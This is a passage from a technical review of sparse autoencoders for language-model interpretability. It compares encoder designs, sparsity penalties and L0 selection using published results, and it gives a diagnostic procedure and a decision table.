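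Limited expressiveness is one source of the encoder gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the encoder must also be trained well enough to return the best code for each input.

### How large the gap is

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They matched each latent to a true feature and averaged the absolute correlations. When the true dictionary was given, replacing the one-pass encoder with a network with a hidden layer raised this score by nearly 10%. Optimizing the codes separately for each input, starting from the encoder's output, scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding predicted the codes more than 10% better than the other methods.

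The comparison with sparse coding may be unfair to the encoders. The nonzero strengths came from a normal distribution, so about half would be negative, and a ReLU cannot output negative values. The network with a hidden layer has the same limitation, so its advantage over the one-pass encoder is better evidence.

The experiments also included autoencoders with 16,896 latents, trained on layer 9 of GPT-2 small. The one-pass ReLU encoder had a normalized squared error of 0.061 with 35.7 active latents on average. An encoder with a hidden layer had an error of 0.055 with 31.1 active latents. Its latents were also easier to explain. When GPT-4o wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict where the latent would fire, the median F1 score was 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the ReLU encoder. However, 22% of its latents were dead, compared with 11% for the ReLU encoder. Each autoencoder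 had its own dictionary, so these differences can't be attributed to the encoder alone. The experiments did not include JumpReLU or TopK.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) isolated the encoder's effect by freezing the dictionaries of trained autoencoders and replacing the encoders with FISTA, the accelerated proximal gradient method. On synthetic data with 10 active features, the correlation with the true codes stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4 for most autoencoders, with or without the replacement. FISTA with the true dictionary reached at least 0.95, and they conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck.

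With 5,000 features, the matched atoms had a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true directions, and the supports were almost entirely wrong. ReLU autoencoders activated about 120 latents, of which 0.9% were correct, and TopK autoencoders activated about 10, of which 3% were correct.

The encoder may matter more than this conclusion suggests. In the appendix, Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that replacing the encoder consistently improved the results, most of all on feature combinations absent from the training data. Their FISTA runs also solved an ℓ1 problem for every autoencoder, including JumpReLU and TopK, whose implied problems are different. The ℓ1 weight was 0.1, a thousand times the training value of 0.0001. They repeated the test with weights from 0.001 to 2 and found at most modest gains, but they tried none as low as the training value.

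The encoder's errors also help shape the dictionary during training. In the two-atom example, suppose the data contain only d₁ and d₂, one at a time. The JumpReLU encoder outputs (1, 0.6) for d₁ and (0.6, 1) for d₂. The decoder that best fits these codes has the atoms (d₁ − 0.6d₂)/0.64 and (d₂ − 0.6d₁)/0.64. It reconstructs both inputs perfectly, but the cosine between its atoms is −0.6 instead of the original 0.6. With this dictionary, (1, 0.6) is the only exact code for d₁, so better inference can't recover the right code, (1, 0). This is the result of a single decoder update, and further training of the encoder might reverse it. In a test on a frozen dictionary, any damage of this kind will count as a fault in the dictionary, even though the encoder caused it.

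### Encoders with more steps

The direct remedy is to take more proximal steps after the first. In the two-atom example, the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD is L = 1.6, so a safe step size is 1/1.6 = 0.625. Starting from the ReLU encoder's (0.9, 0.5), the next two ℓ1 steps give (0.71, 0.16) and (0.77, 0.11). The second latent becomes zero at the sixth step, and the first then approaches 0.9. For JumpReLU, one more step from (1, 0.6) sets the false latent to zero.

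*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* builds such steps into the encoder:

z_new = AbsTopK(Sz + Wᵀ(x − b)).

The encoder starts from z = 0 and applies this update five times, with the same learned matrices S and W each time. Ordinary proximal gradient steps would use S = I − μDᵀD and W = μD. With 4,096 latents, a full matrix S has about 16.8 million entries, more than five times as many as W has for 768-dimensional inputs.

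On the synthetic data described earlier, the extra steps cut the squared error from 0.318 to 0.001. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, they cut it from 0.237 to 0.191, but the average overlap between the supports from two training runs fell from 0.585 to 0.356, much as it did on Pythia. On Pythia, accuracy at detecting known concepts barely changed, from 0.907 to 0.908, but the score on a test of removing spurious correlations worsened from 0.348 to 0.293.

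Matching pursuit encoders choose latents one at a time. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced them to sparse autoencoders, and *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the procedure. The encoder picks the atom with the largest inner product with the residual, uses that inner product as the latent's value, subtracts the atom's contribution and repeats. It has no separate encoder weights. After each step, the residual is orthogonal to the atom just chosen, so an overlapping atom's inner product with the residual excludes what the chosen atom has already explained.

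For x = d₁, this gives the correct code (1, 0). For x = 2d₁ + d₂, it sets the first latent to 2.6 instead of 2 because of interference from the second feature, then sets the second latent to 0.64 instead of 1. The squared error is 0.23, much lower than the 2.66 of one-pass TopK with k = 2, but further proximal steps would bring it to zero. Correcting the 2.6 would require a negative contribution from d₁, which nonnegative selection doesn't allow.

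In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, a practitioner trained matching pursuit SAEs with about 32,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. These SAEs reconstructed activations better than BatchTopK SAEs with the same average sparsity, at both 85 and 265 active latents. But they were worse at detecting known concepts and showed more feature absorption, where a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one already encodes the general feature. Each selection takes as much computation as a full pass through an ordinary encoder. Without a limit on the number of selections, training could take over 100 hours, compared with about 2 hours for an ordinary SAE. The practitioner does not consider the comparison rigorous.

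Vafaii and colleagues obtained better results with BeFOND, which also has no trained encoder. BeFOND repeatedly updates the probability that each latent is on, lowering that probability when other active latents already explain the input. On the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 524,000 latents and 50 million training tokens, single BeFOND latents detected known concepts with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the best one-pass autoencoder trained on the same budget. On a test of changing one attribute of an entity without changing others, BeFOND scored 0.827 and BatchTopK 0.748.

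The repeated updates alone cannot explain these gains, because another iterative method, which trained its dictionary with Adam, reached only 75.1% and 0.685. BeFOND also gives rare features larger dictionary updates. Its codes are probabilities, so it solves none of the three penalized problems.

### Alternating between codes and dictionary

Once the codes are fixed, the best decoder can be found exactly by ordinary least squares. Budd and colleagues use this in PAM-SGD, which alternates between taking gradient steps on the encoder and solving for the decoder. Extra terms penalize large changes from the previous parameters. Budd and colleagues prove that the loss never rises and that the parameters converge to a critical point if they stay bounded. But the proof assumes that the encoder update is also exact, and PAM-SGD's gradient steps only approximate it. In their experiments on handwritten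 digits and Gemma 2 2B, PAM-SGD outperformed ordinary gradient descent when training data were scarce.

PAM-SGD keeps the one-pass encoder, so it can narrow the gap only by finding better encoder weights. Its exact decoder step also carries the risk shown above, because it fits the dictionary to whatever codes the encoder produces.

Classical dictionary learning avoids this by optimizing the codes as well. Barin-Pacela and colleagues alternated FISTA with dictionary updates. With 100 synthetic features and at least 1,000 training samples, the correlation with the true codes was about 0.98, but it fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features. On Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, classifiers trained on the resulting codes averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight text datasets, compared with 94.6% for TopK codes and 95.6% for the raw activations.

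### A checking procedure

The following check works for any trained autoencoder and doesn't require knowing the true features. It should ideally include inputs from outside the training distribution, where one-pass encoders tend to do worse.

1. **Fix the problem.** Freeze D and b. Rescale every atom to length 1 and multiply its latent by the old length. For a training loss of squared error plus α times the penalty, set λ = α/2. If the loss averages the squared error over the d dimensions, use αd/2. For TopK, use the same k as in training.

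2. **Find a safe step size.** Multiply a random vector repeatedly by DDᵀ, rescaling it to length 1 each time. The factor by which its length grows approaches L from below, so choose μ slightly smaller than 1/L.

3. **Run proximal gradient steps.** Compute v = z − μDᵀ(Dz + b − x) and apply the activation to v. The ReLU shift is μλ and the JumpReLU threshold is √(2μλ), while TopK keeps its k. Start once from the encoder's code and once from zero. With this step size, the objective cannot rise, even for the two nonconvex penalties.

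4. **Compare objective values and supports.** The fall in the objective from the encoder's code to the best code found measures the gap. Next, keep the encoder's support and optimize only the values. Whatever this recovers comes from wrong values, and the rest comes from missing latents. For the supports, use the overlap measure from the earlier comparison of training runs.

5. **Test the optimality conditions.** Let r = x − b − Dz be the residual and g_i = d_i·r.

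| Penalty | Active latents | Inactive latents | If all conditions hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative ℓ1 | g_i = λ | g_i ≤ λ | the code is optimal |
| Nonnegative ℓ0 | g_i = 0 and z_i ≥ √(2λ) | g_i ≤ √(2λ) | changing one latent cannot help |
| At most k active | g_i = 0 | g_j ≤ 0 if there is room; otherwise g_j + z_i d_i·d_j ≤ z_i for every active i | adding or swapping one latent cannot help |

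In the two-atom example, the ReLU code has g = (−0.2, −0.44), where both entries should be 0.1. The JumpReLU code has g = (−0.36, −0.6), where both should be 0. Values this low on active latents mean overlapping latents count the same part of the input twice. A value that is too high on an inactive latent means the encoder left out a useful latent.

For the ℓ1 penalty, the residual r also gives a lower bound on the objective. Shrinking r, if necessary, yields a vector y whose inner product with every atom is at most λ. Every code then has an objective of at least y·(x − b) − ½‖y‖². At the code (0.9, 0), this bound is 0.095, which equals the objective, so the code is optimal.

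No such guarantee exists for ℓ0 or TopK. In the earlier five-atom dictionary, TopK steps with k = 2 can stop at two b atoms with values of 0.276 each. That code passes every test in the table, although the exact pair a₁ and a₂ is better. Running the steps from several starting points makes such a failure easier to detect.

6. **Compare the prices.** For a tied ReLU encoder, compare λ_i = −(b_e,i + d_i·b) with α/2. For JumpReLU, compare θ_i²/2 with α/2. If the prices are too high mainly for latents with strong interference near their thresholds, the thresholds are probably compensating for overlap. If there are few inputs near a threshold, its exact value means little. For untied encoders, first check that each encoder column points in nearly the same direction as its atom.

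The results point to different repairs:

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizing the values on the same support closes the gap | shrinkage or double counting | refit the values |
| The gap remains after refitting | the encoder misses useful latents | more encoder steps or matching pursuit |
| ℓ1 runs from different starts end at different objectives | too few steps, or a step size that is too large | recompute L and continue |
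| ℓ0 or TopK runs end at different objectives | local minima | more starting points |
| Objectives agree but supports differ | the dictionary allows several nearly equal codes | a dictionary with less overlap |
| The gap is small but reconstruction is poor | the dictionary, or a penalty that is too strong | retrain the dictionary or weaken the penalty |

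## Choosing a penalty and its strength

The proximal derivation assigns a penalty to each activation function but gives no reason to prefer one. Training a sparse autoencoder requires choosing an activation function and then the strength of its penalty, which is set by a coefficient α for ReLU and JumpReLU or a number k for TopK. Published comparisons usually fix L0, the average number of active latents per input, and measure how well each activation function reconstructs the input.

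### Reconstruction at equal sparsity

Gao and colleagues trained ReLU, ProLU, gated and TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents. At equal L0, TopK had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU and ProLU, and about the same error as the gated version. The gap between TopK and ReLU grew as they added latents. On GPT-2 small, with 131,072 latents, TopK also preserved the language model's predictions better than all the others.

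An autoencoder can achieve low error without revealing any structure in the activations. Gao and colleagues give the example of one with k = 1 and unlimited latents, which could place an atom near every possible activation vector and so reconstruct them all. They therefore tested the latents directly. First they measured how well the best single latent predicted the labels in each of 61 datasets, on properties such as sentiment. TopK latents generally did better than ReLU latents. Then they described each latent by the short token patterns that make it fire. For TopK, these patterns covered more than 1.5 times as large a share of the latent's activations as for ReLU, with slightly lower precision. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that ReLU latents fire spuriously more often.

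In *Jumping Ahead*, also from 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, TopK and gated autoencoders at three places in each of three layers of Gemma 2 9B. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens. At equal L0, JumpReLU consistently preserved the model's predictions better than the gated version, and it matched or slightly beat TopK.

Five people rated the interpretability of 405 latents, 135 per activation function, and the ratings had similar distributions. With 135 ratings, the margin of error on a proportion near one half is about 8 percentage points, which is too large to rule out a moderate difference. Rajamanoharan and colleagues picked the autoencoders whose L0 was closest to 20, 75 and 150, and Bussmann and colleagues object that this compared autoencoders with significantly different sparsity. The JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had more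 latents that fired on over 10% of tokens, though fewer than 80 in each. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called JumpReLU only "a mild improvement".

### Penalty or training?

Shrinkage explains part of ReLU's deficit. The 2024 results provide a natural experiment for the other activation functions, because ProLU with negative biases, gated encoders with shared weights and JumpReLU have the same kind of implied penalty but differ in their training penalties and in how they learn the threshold.

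The implied penalty does not seem to determine performance, since ProLU, the gated version and JumpReLU share one but performed differently. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, ProLU reconstructed worse than TopK, and the gated version did about as well as TopK. In a separate study on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU did at least as well as TopK. The ranking is rough because the two studies used different models and dictionary sizes. Still, changing the training method for one implied penalty seems to matter at least as much as switching from that penalty to TopK's.

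BatchTopK is a second case, because after training it becomes a JumpReLU encoder with one threshold for all latents. *Sparse but Wrong* compared it with ordinary JumpReLU on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, training both on 1 billion tokens with the revised JumpReLU method. Both were poor at detecting known concepts at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK at high L0. Separate thresholds may be the reason, as the paper suggests. But JumpReLU training also adjusts the thresholds along with the other parameters, whereas BatchTopK's cutoff receives no gradient, so the experiment can't show which difference explains the result.

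The threshold fell as L0 rose in the BatchTopK autoencoders, as expected, but it rose with L0 in the JumpReLU autoencoders. The implied penalty θ_i²/2 therefore tended to be higher in the JumpReLU autoencoders with more active latents. Their encoder biases also rose, which probably offset the higher thresholds. Measured L0 is therefore a better basis than θ for comparing autoencoders.

The length of training also matters. Bussmann and colleagues trained on 1 billion tokens, and JumpReLU might have done better with more. The comparison by Zhu and colleagues described below used only about 123 million.

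JumpReLU treats each latent separately, while TopK needs a partial sort, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced with a faster approximation. But TopK and BatchTopK let the user set L0 directly. With JumpReLU and ReLU, reaching a chosen L0 usually takes several training runs with different values of α.

### Allowing negative codes

AbsTopK drops the nonnegativity constraint, so one latent can represent both ends of an axis, such as male and female. Zhu and colleagues compared it with TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, at two layers of each. They set k to about a tenth of the activation vector's length, so k was 256 for Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error in most settings.

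They also ran six tests from SAEBench, a public benchmark. These are the averages of their scores over the eight layers, where higher is better:

| Test | TopK | JumpReLU | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous biology knowledge | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Avoiding feature absorption | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Removing spurious correlations | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Switching off one concept without affecting others | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
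| Changing one attribute of an entity without changing others | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

In Zhu and colleagues' results, AbsTopK was best in 40 of the 48 combinations of layer and test, tied in one and lost in seven, although they write that it outperforms TopK and JumpReLU across all the tasks. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, it scored 0.74 on removing hazardous knowledge, against 0.80 for TopK. At layer 4 of Pythia-70M, it scored 0.57 on detecting concepts, against 0.62 for JumpReLU.

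AbsTopK clearly leads only on the tests of spurious correlations and of switching off single concepts. Both tests measure the effect of disabling latents. A latent that covers both ends of an axis might help because disabling it removes the whole axis. On the other four tests, the averages differ by at most 0.03, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so these gaps are hard to judge.

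The comparison also favours AbsTopK in two ways. First, one of its latents can replace two nonnegative latents with opposite atoms, so with the same number of latents, its dictionary is effectively twice as large. Giving TopK twice as many latents would show how much of AbsTopK's lead comes from this. Second, Zhu and colleagues adjusted JumpReLU's threshold by hand to vary its sparsity, which loses much of the benefit of learning a threshold for each latent. In the earlier comparison of training runs on Pythia-160M, TopK had a slightly lower error than AbsTopK.

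A sparse autoencoder may not be necessary for a concept that is already known and labelled. Zhu and colleagues also steered the models with the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. On HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, this method beat AbsTopK in three of four settings, by at most one point. AbsTopK preserved general ability equally well or slightly better.

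### Which concepts a latent can isolate

Hindupur and colleagues ask whether a single latent can fire for only one concept. The answer depends on the latent's receptive field, which is a half-space for ReLU and JumpReLU and a union of pyramids for TopK.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on a half-space, and a half-space that contains a point between two others must also contain at least one of those two. If the activations for "warm" lie between those for "cold" and "hot", a latent that fires on all of "warm" therefore also fires on some of "cold" or "hot". TopK keeps only the k largest latents, so a latent can fire on "warm" but not on "cold" or "hot" if the three concepts lie in different directions from b. But without an encoder bias, lengthening x − b doesn't change which latents are largest, so two concepts that share a direction from b and differ only in strength activate the same latents.

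Hindupur and colleagues tested this on clusters of points in two dimensions, some of which no straight line could separate from the rest. They scored each latent by F1, which combines the share of its activations that fall in a cluster with the share of the cluster it fires on. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1, the maximum, on a separable cluster, but never above 0.5 on an inseparable one. A latent that fires on a whole cluster and on two others of the same size would score 0.5. TopK's scores were similar on both kinds of cluster but fairly low.

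TopK does poorly when concepts need different numbers of latents. In a second experiment, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space had dimensions 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK reduced the error on a cluster below 20% of its variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. With k = 32, it could do this for the first three clusters but not the last two. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and stayed below 20% on nearly all of them.

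Trained networks showed both problems in milder form. Hindupur and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and treated the parts of speech as concepts. TopK needed a different k for each part of speech to bring the error below 5%. For ReLU and JumpReLU, the best F1 scores peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech. On the vision model DINOv2, with ten image classes and 200 latents, the F1 scores of ReLU and JumpReLU varied widely between classes. SpaDE, the encoder that applies sparsemax to distances from prototypes, had the most specific latents in both experiments.

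SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates the concepts, and its latents can become overly specialized when sparsity is too high. All these experiments also used mutually exclusive concepts. A token in a language model usually has many features at once, so it is unclear how often a half-space or a fixed k is the limiting factor in language models.

Simpler methods than a new kind of encoder can at least let the number of active latents vary between inputs. BatchTopK shares a budget of active latents across a batch, and *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2026) sets the number according to the complexity of the input.

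### Too few active latents

Once the activation function is fixed, the penalty's strength cannot be chosen by minimizing reconstruction error, because the error keeps falling as L0 rises. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error of TopK autoencoders on GPT-4. With 131,072 latents, the formula gives an error of 0.42 of the variance at k = 32 and 0.34 at k = 128. Reaching 0.34 at k = 32 would take roughly 19 times as many latents.

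*Sparse but Wrong* argues that the correct L0 is the number of features that are actually active, and that using a different value damages the dictionary. Even a slightly low L0 makes latents mix correlated features. In the paper's smallest toy model, the mixing grew with the strength of the correlation.

When features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them, although the paper's theorem predicts mixing whenever features occur together, even if they are independent. The difference is probably due to the theorem's assumption that the autoencoder has no biases. A decoder bias can supply the average contribution of a feature that the code leaves out, and mixing then helps only when features are correlated.

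The negative components that atoms acquire when features exclude each other could be especially problematic for steering. In the paper's hypothetical example, a latent for French poetry contains a negative "Harry Potter" component because the two rarely occur together. Strengthening this latent would push the model in a direction that may not correspond to any concept. The paper suggests this is one reason steering with sparse autoencoders often disappoints.

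A low L0 also makes reconstruction error a misleading way to compare activation functions. In the earlier toy model with 11 active features on average, the mixed dictionary had lower error than the correct one, so researchers relying on a plot of error against L0 would have rejected the correct dictionary.

If language models behave the same way, the comparisons at an L0 of 16 or 32 may partly reward mixing. But this objection does not apply to Gao and colleagues' tests with labelled datasets, where TopK also beat ReLU.

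The evidence from language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true features. *Sparse but Wrong* trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and tested how well small groups of latents could detect concepts in over 100 tasks. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the paper gives 200 to 250 as the right value. Most of the public autoencoders it surveyed have an L0 below 100, although they cover many models and layers.

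### Too many active latents

Too high an L0 also mixes features, but in the toy model with 11 active features it left many latents unaffected, whereas an L0 of 5 affected all of them. Gao and colleagues had earlier seen a similar peak on GPT-2 small. Raising k first improved the detection of known properties, then worsened it, and results were poor by k = 512, two thirds of the model's 768 dimensions.

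Other tests show that the best k depends on the use. Simple token patterns described latents better when k was small. But disabling a single latent had effects concentrated on fewer output tokens when k was larger, up to a point. Someone who wants latents with short descriptions may therefore prefer a lower L0 than someone who wants to trace how a latent affects the output.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that each concept has a single direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, concepts such as temperature, age and colour trace smooth curves or surfaces. An autoencoder captures such a shape well if a small, fixed group of latents represents all of it.

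In synthetic data built from known shapes, autoencoders with 512 latents captured the shapes best near k = 4. A smaller k split each shape into fragments covered by unrelated latents, while a larger k made many redundant latents fire at every point. Bhalla and colleagues also found fragmented shapes in autoencoders for language models, so inspecting latents one at a time can miss the concept a shape represents altogether.

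Sparsity also affects feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, absorption could occur even when the specific feature sometimes appeared without the general one, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty. Tying the encoder to the decoder eliminated absorption in these toy models, but it may not do so in language models, since the matching pursuit autoencoders described earlier also have no separate encoder weights and showed more absorption on Gemma 2 2B.

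### Finding a good L0

*Sparse but Wrong* proposes a measure that needs no labels. It is the average absolute cosine between atoms,

c_dec = average of |cos(d_i, d_j)| over all pairs i < j.

The idea is that mixing features makes atoms more alike. If the true features are orthogonal and two unit-length atoms each contain 0.3 of the same third feature, their cosine similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. In the toy model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

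On Llama 3.2 1B, c_dec also had a clear minimum, but on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0. On both models, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and detection of known concepts was best just above that value. For comparison, random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017.

A low c_dec does not prove that a dictionary is good. The paper's proof assumes orthogonal features, but related concepts in a language model may well have overlapping directions. An autoencoder that represents them correctly would then have a higher c_dec than one that misses the overlap. The paper recommends c_dec mainly for ruling out an L0 that is too low, alongside other tests where labels exist.

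A single L0 may not suit all latents. On Gemma 2 2B, most BatchTopK atoms had smaller inner products with typical inputs at an L0 of 750 than at 200, which suggests less mixing, but a group of atoms had unusually large ones. A possible explanation given in the paper is that some latents were firing too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU can adjust each latent's threshold separately. In the toy model, it reached an L0 near 11 for a wide range of α values, and on Gemma 2 2B its c_dec rose less at high L0 than BatchTopK's.

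The findings suggest a procedure:

1. Fix the number of latents first. In the toy model with 50 features, an autoencoder with only 25 latents did best at an L0 of about 7.6 instead of 11, so a good L0 for one dictionary size may be wrong for another.
2. Train at several values of L0, for example 50, 100, 200 and 400. With ReLU or JumpReLU, adjust α until the measured L0 is close to each value.
3. Plot c_dec against L0 and discard the values where it rises sharply at the low end.
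4. Choose among the rest by testing the intended use.
5. If L0 changes during training, start high and lower it. In the toy model, autoencoders that started at 20 and ended at 11 learned the right features, but those that started at 2 never fully recovered.

*Sparse but Wrong* tried to automate the search by adjusting L0 during training to minimize c_dec. This worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

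The fourth step matters because good reconstruction does not guarantee that the codes keep the information a user needs. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) finds that reconstruction quality does not determine which linear readouts (classifiers or predictors that take a weighted sum of their inputs) survive sparse compression. If the codes will feed a monitor for some property, the test should measure that property.

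### Latents that are almost always active

Latents that fire on a large share of tokens seem to be a sign of too little sparsity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found almost no such latents in their sparsest autoencoders. But a strict limit on active latents may also remove a real signal that is dense.

Some of these latents do seem to reflect the language model. According to *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, they align with the directions in which activations vary most, and they reconstruct part of the matrix that turns activations into output tokens. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues suggest that activations contain a dense, low-dimensional component that no sparse code represents well, and they add a small linear path beside the autoencoder to carry it. If they are right, changing k or the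 activation function will not fix these latents.

### A decision table

BatchTopK and JumpReLU with the revised training method are both reasonable defaults for a language model about which little is known, because they let the number of active latents vary. BatchTopK is easier to use when a particular L0 matters or the training run is short. JumpReLU works better at high L0. Published autoencoders already fix these choices. For example, Gao and colleagues released TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and the 2026 autoencoders for Qwen3 use JumpReLU.

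One advantage of the ℓ1 penalty is that it is the only one of the three for which a simple bound can prove that a code is optimal. It also gave more consistent features than TopK across training runs in Chen and colleagues' comparison.

| Property of the data or task | Penalty to favour | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The number of active features varies widely between inputs | nonnegative ℓ0 (JumpReLU), or a limit shared across a batch (BatchTopK) | TopK's error is much higher on some kinds of input |
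| The number of active features is nearly constant | at most k per input (TopK) | the weakest latents that TopK keeps barely reduce the error |
| Features need different thresholds | nonnegative ℓ0 with one threshold per latent | under BatchTopK, some latents fire on unrelated inputs while others miss clear cases |
| Features are strongly correlated | any, with L0 high enough | c_dec rises sharply compared with runs at higher L0 |
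| Concepts differ in angle, but no half-space separates them | at most k per input | ReLU or JumpReLU latents also fire for neighbouring concepts, whatever the L0 |
| Concepts share a direction and differ in strength | none of the three; try sparsemax on distances | F1 stays low for every activation function and L0 |
| Concepts have two opposite ends | at most k, with negative codes allowed (AbsTopK) | the dictionary contains many pairs of nearly opposite atoms |
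| A concept traces a curve or surface | any, with latents interpreted in groups | many latents each cover a narrow range of values |
| Part of the activation is dense | any, plus a small linear path with no sparsity penalty | a few latents fire on most tokens and match the main directions of variance |
| The training run is short | at most k, per input or per batch | JumpReLU's L0 is still changing when training ends |
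| Provably optimal codes matter more than accurate strengths | nonnegative ℓ1 (shifted ReLU) | the reconstruction bias γ is well below 1 |
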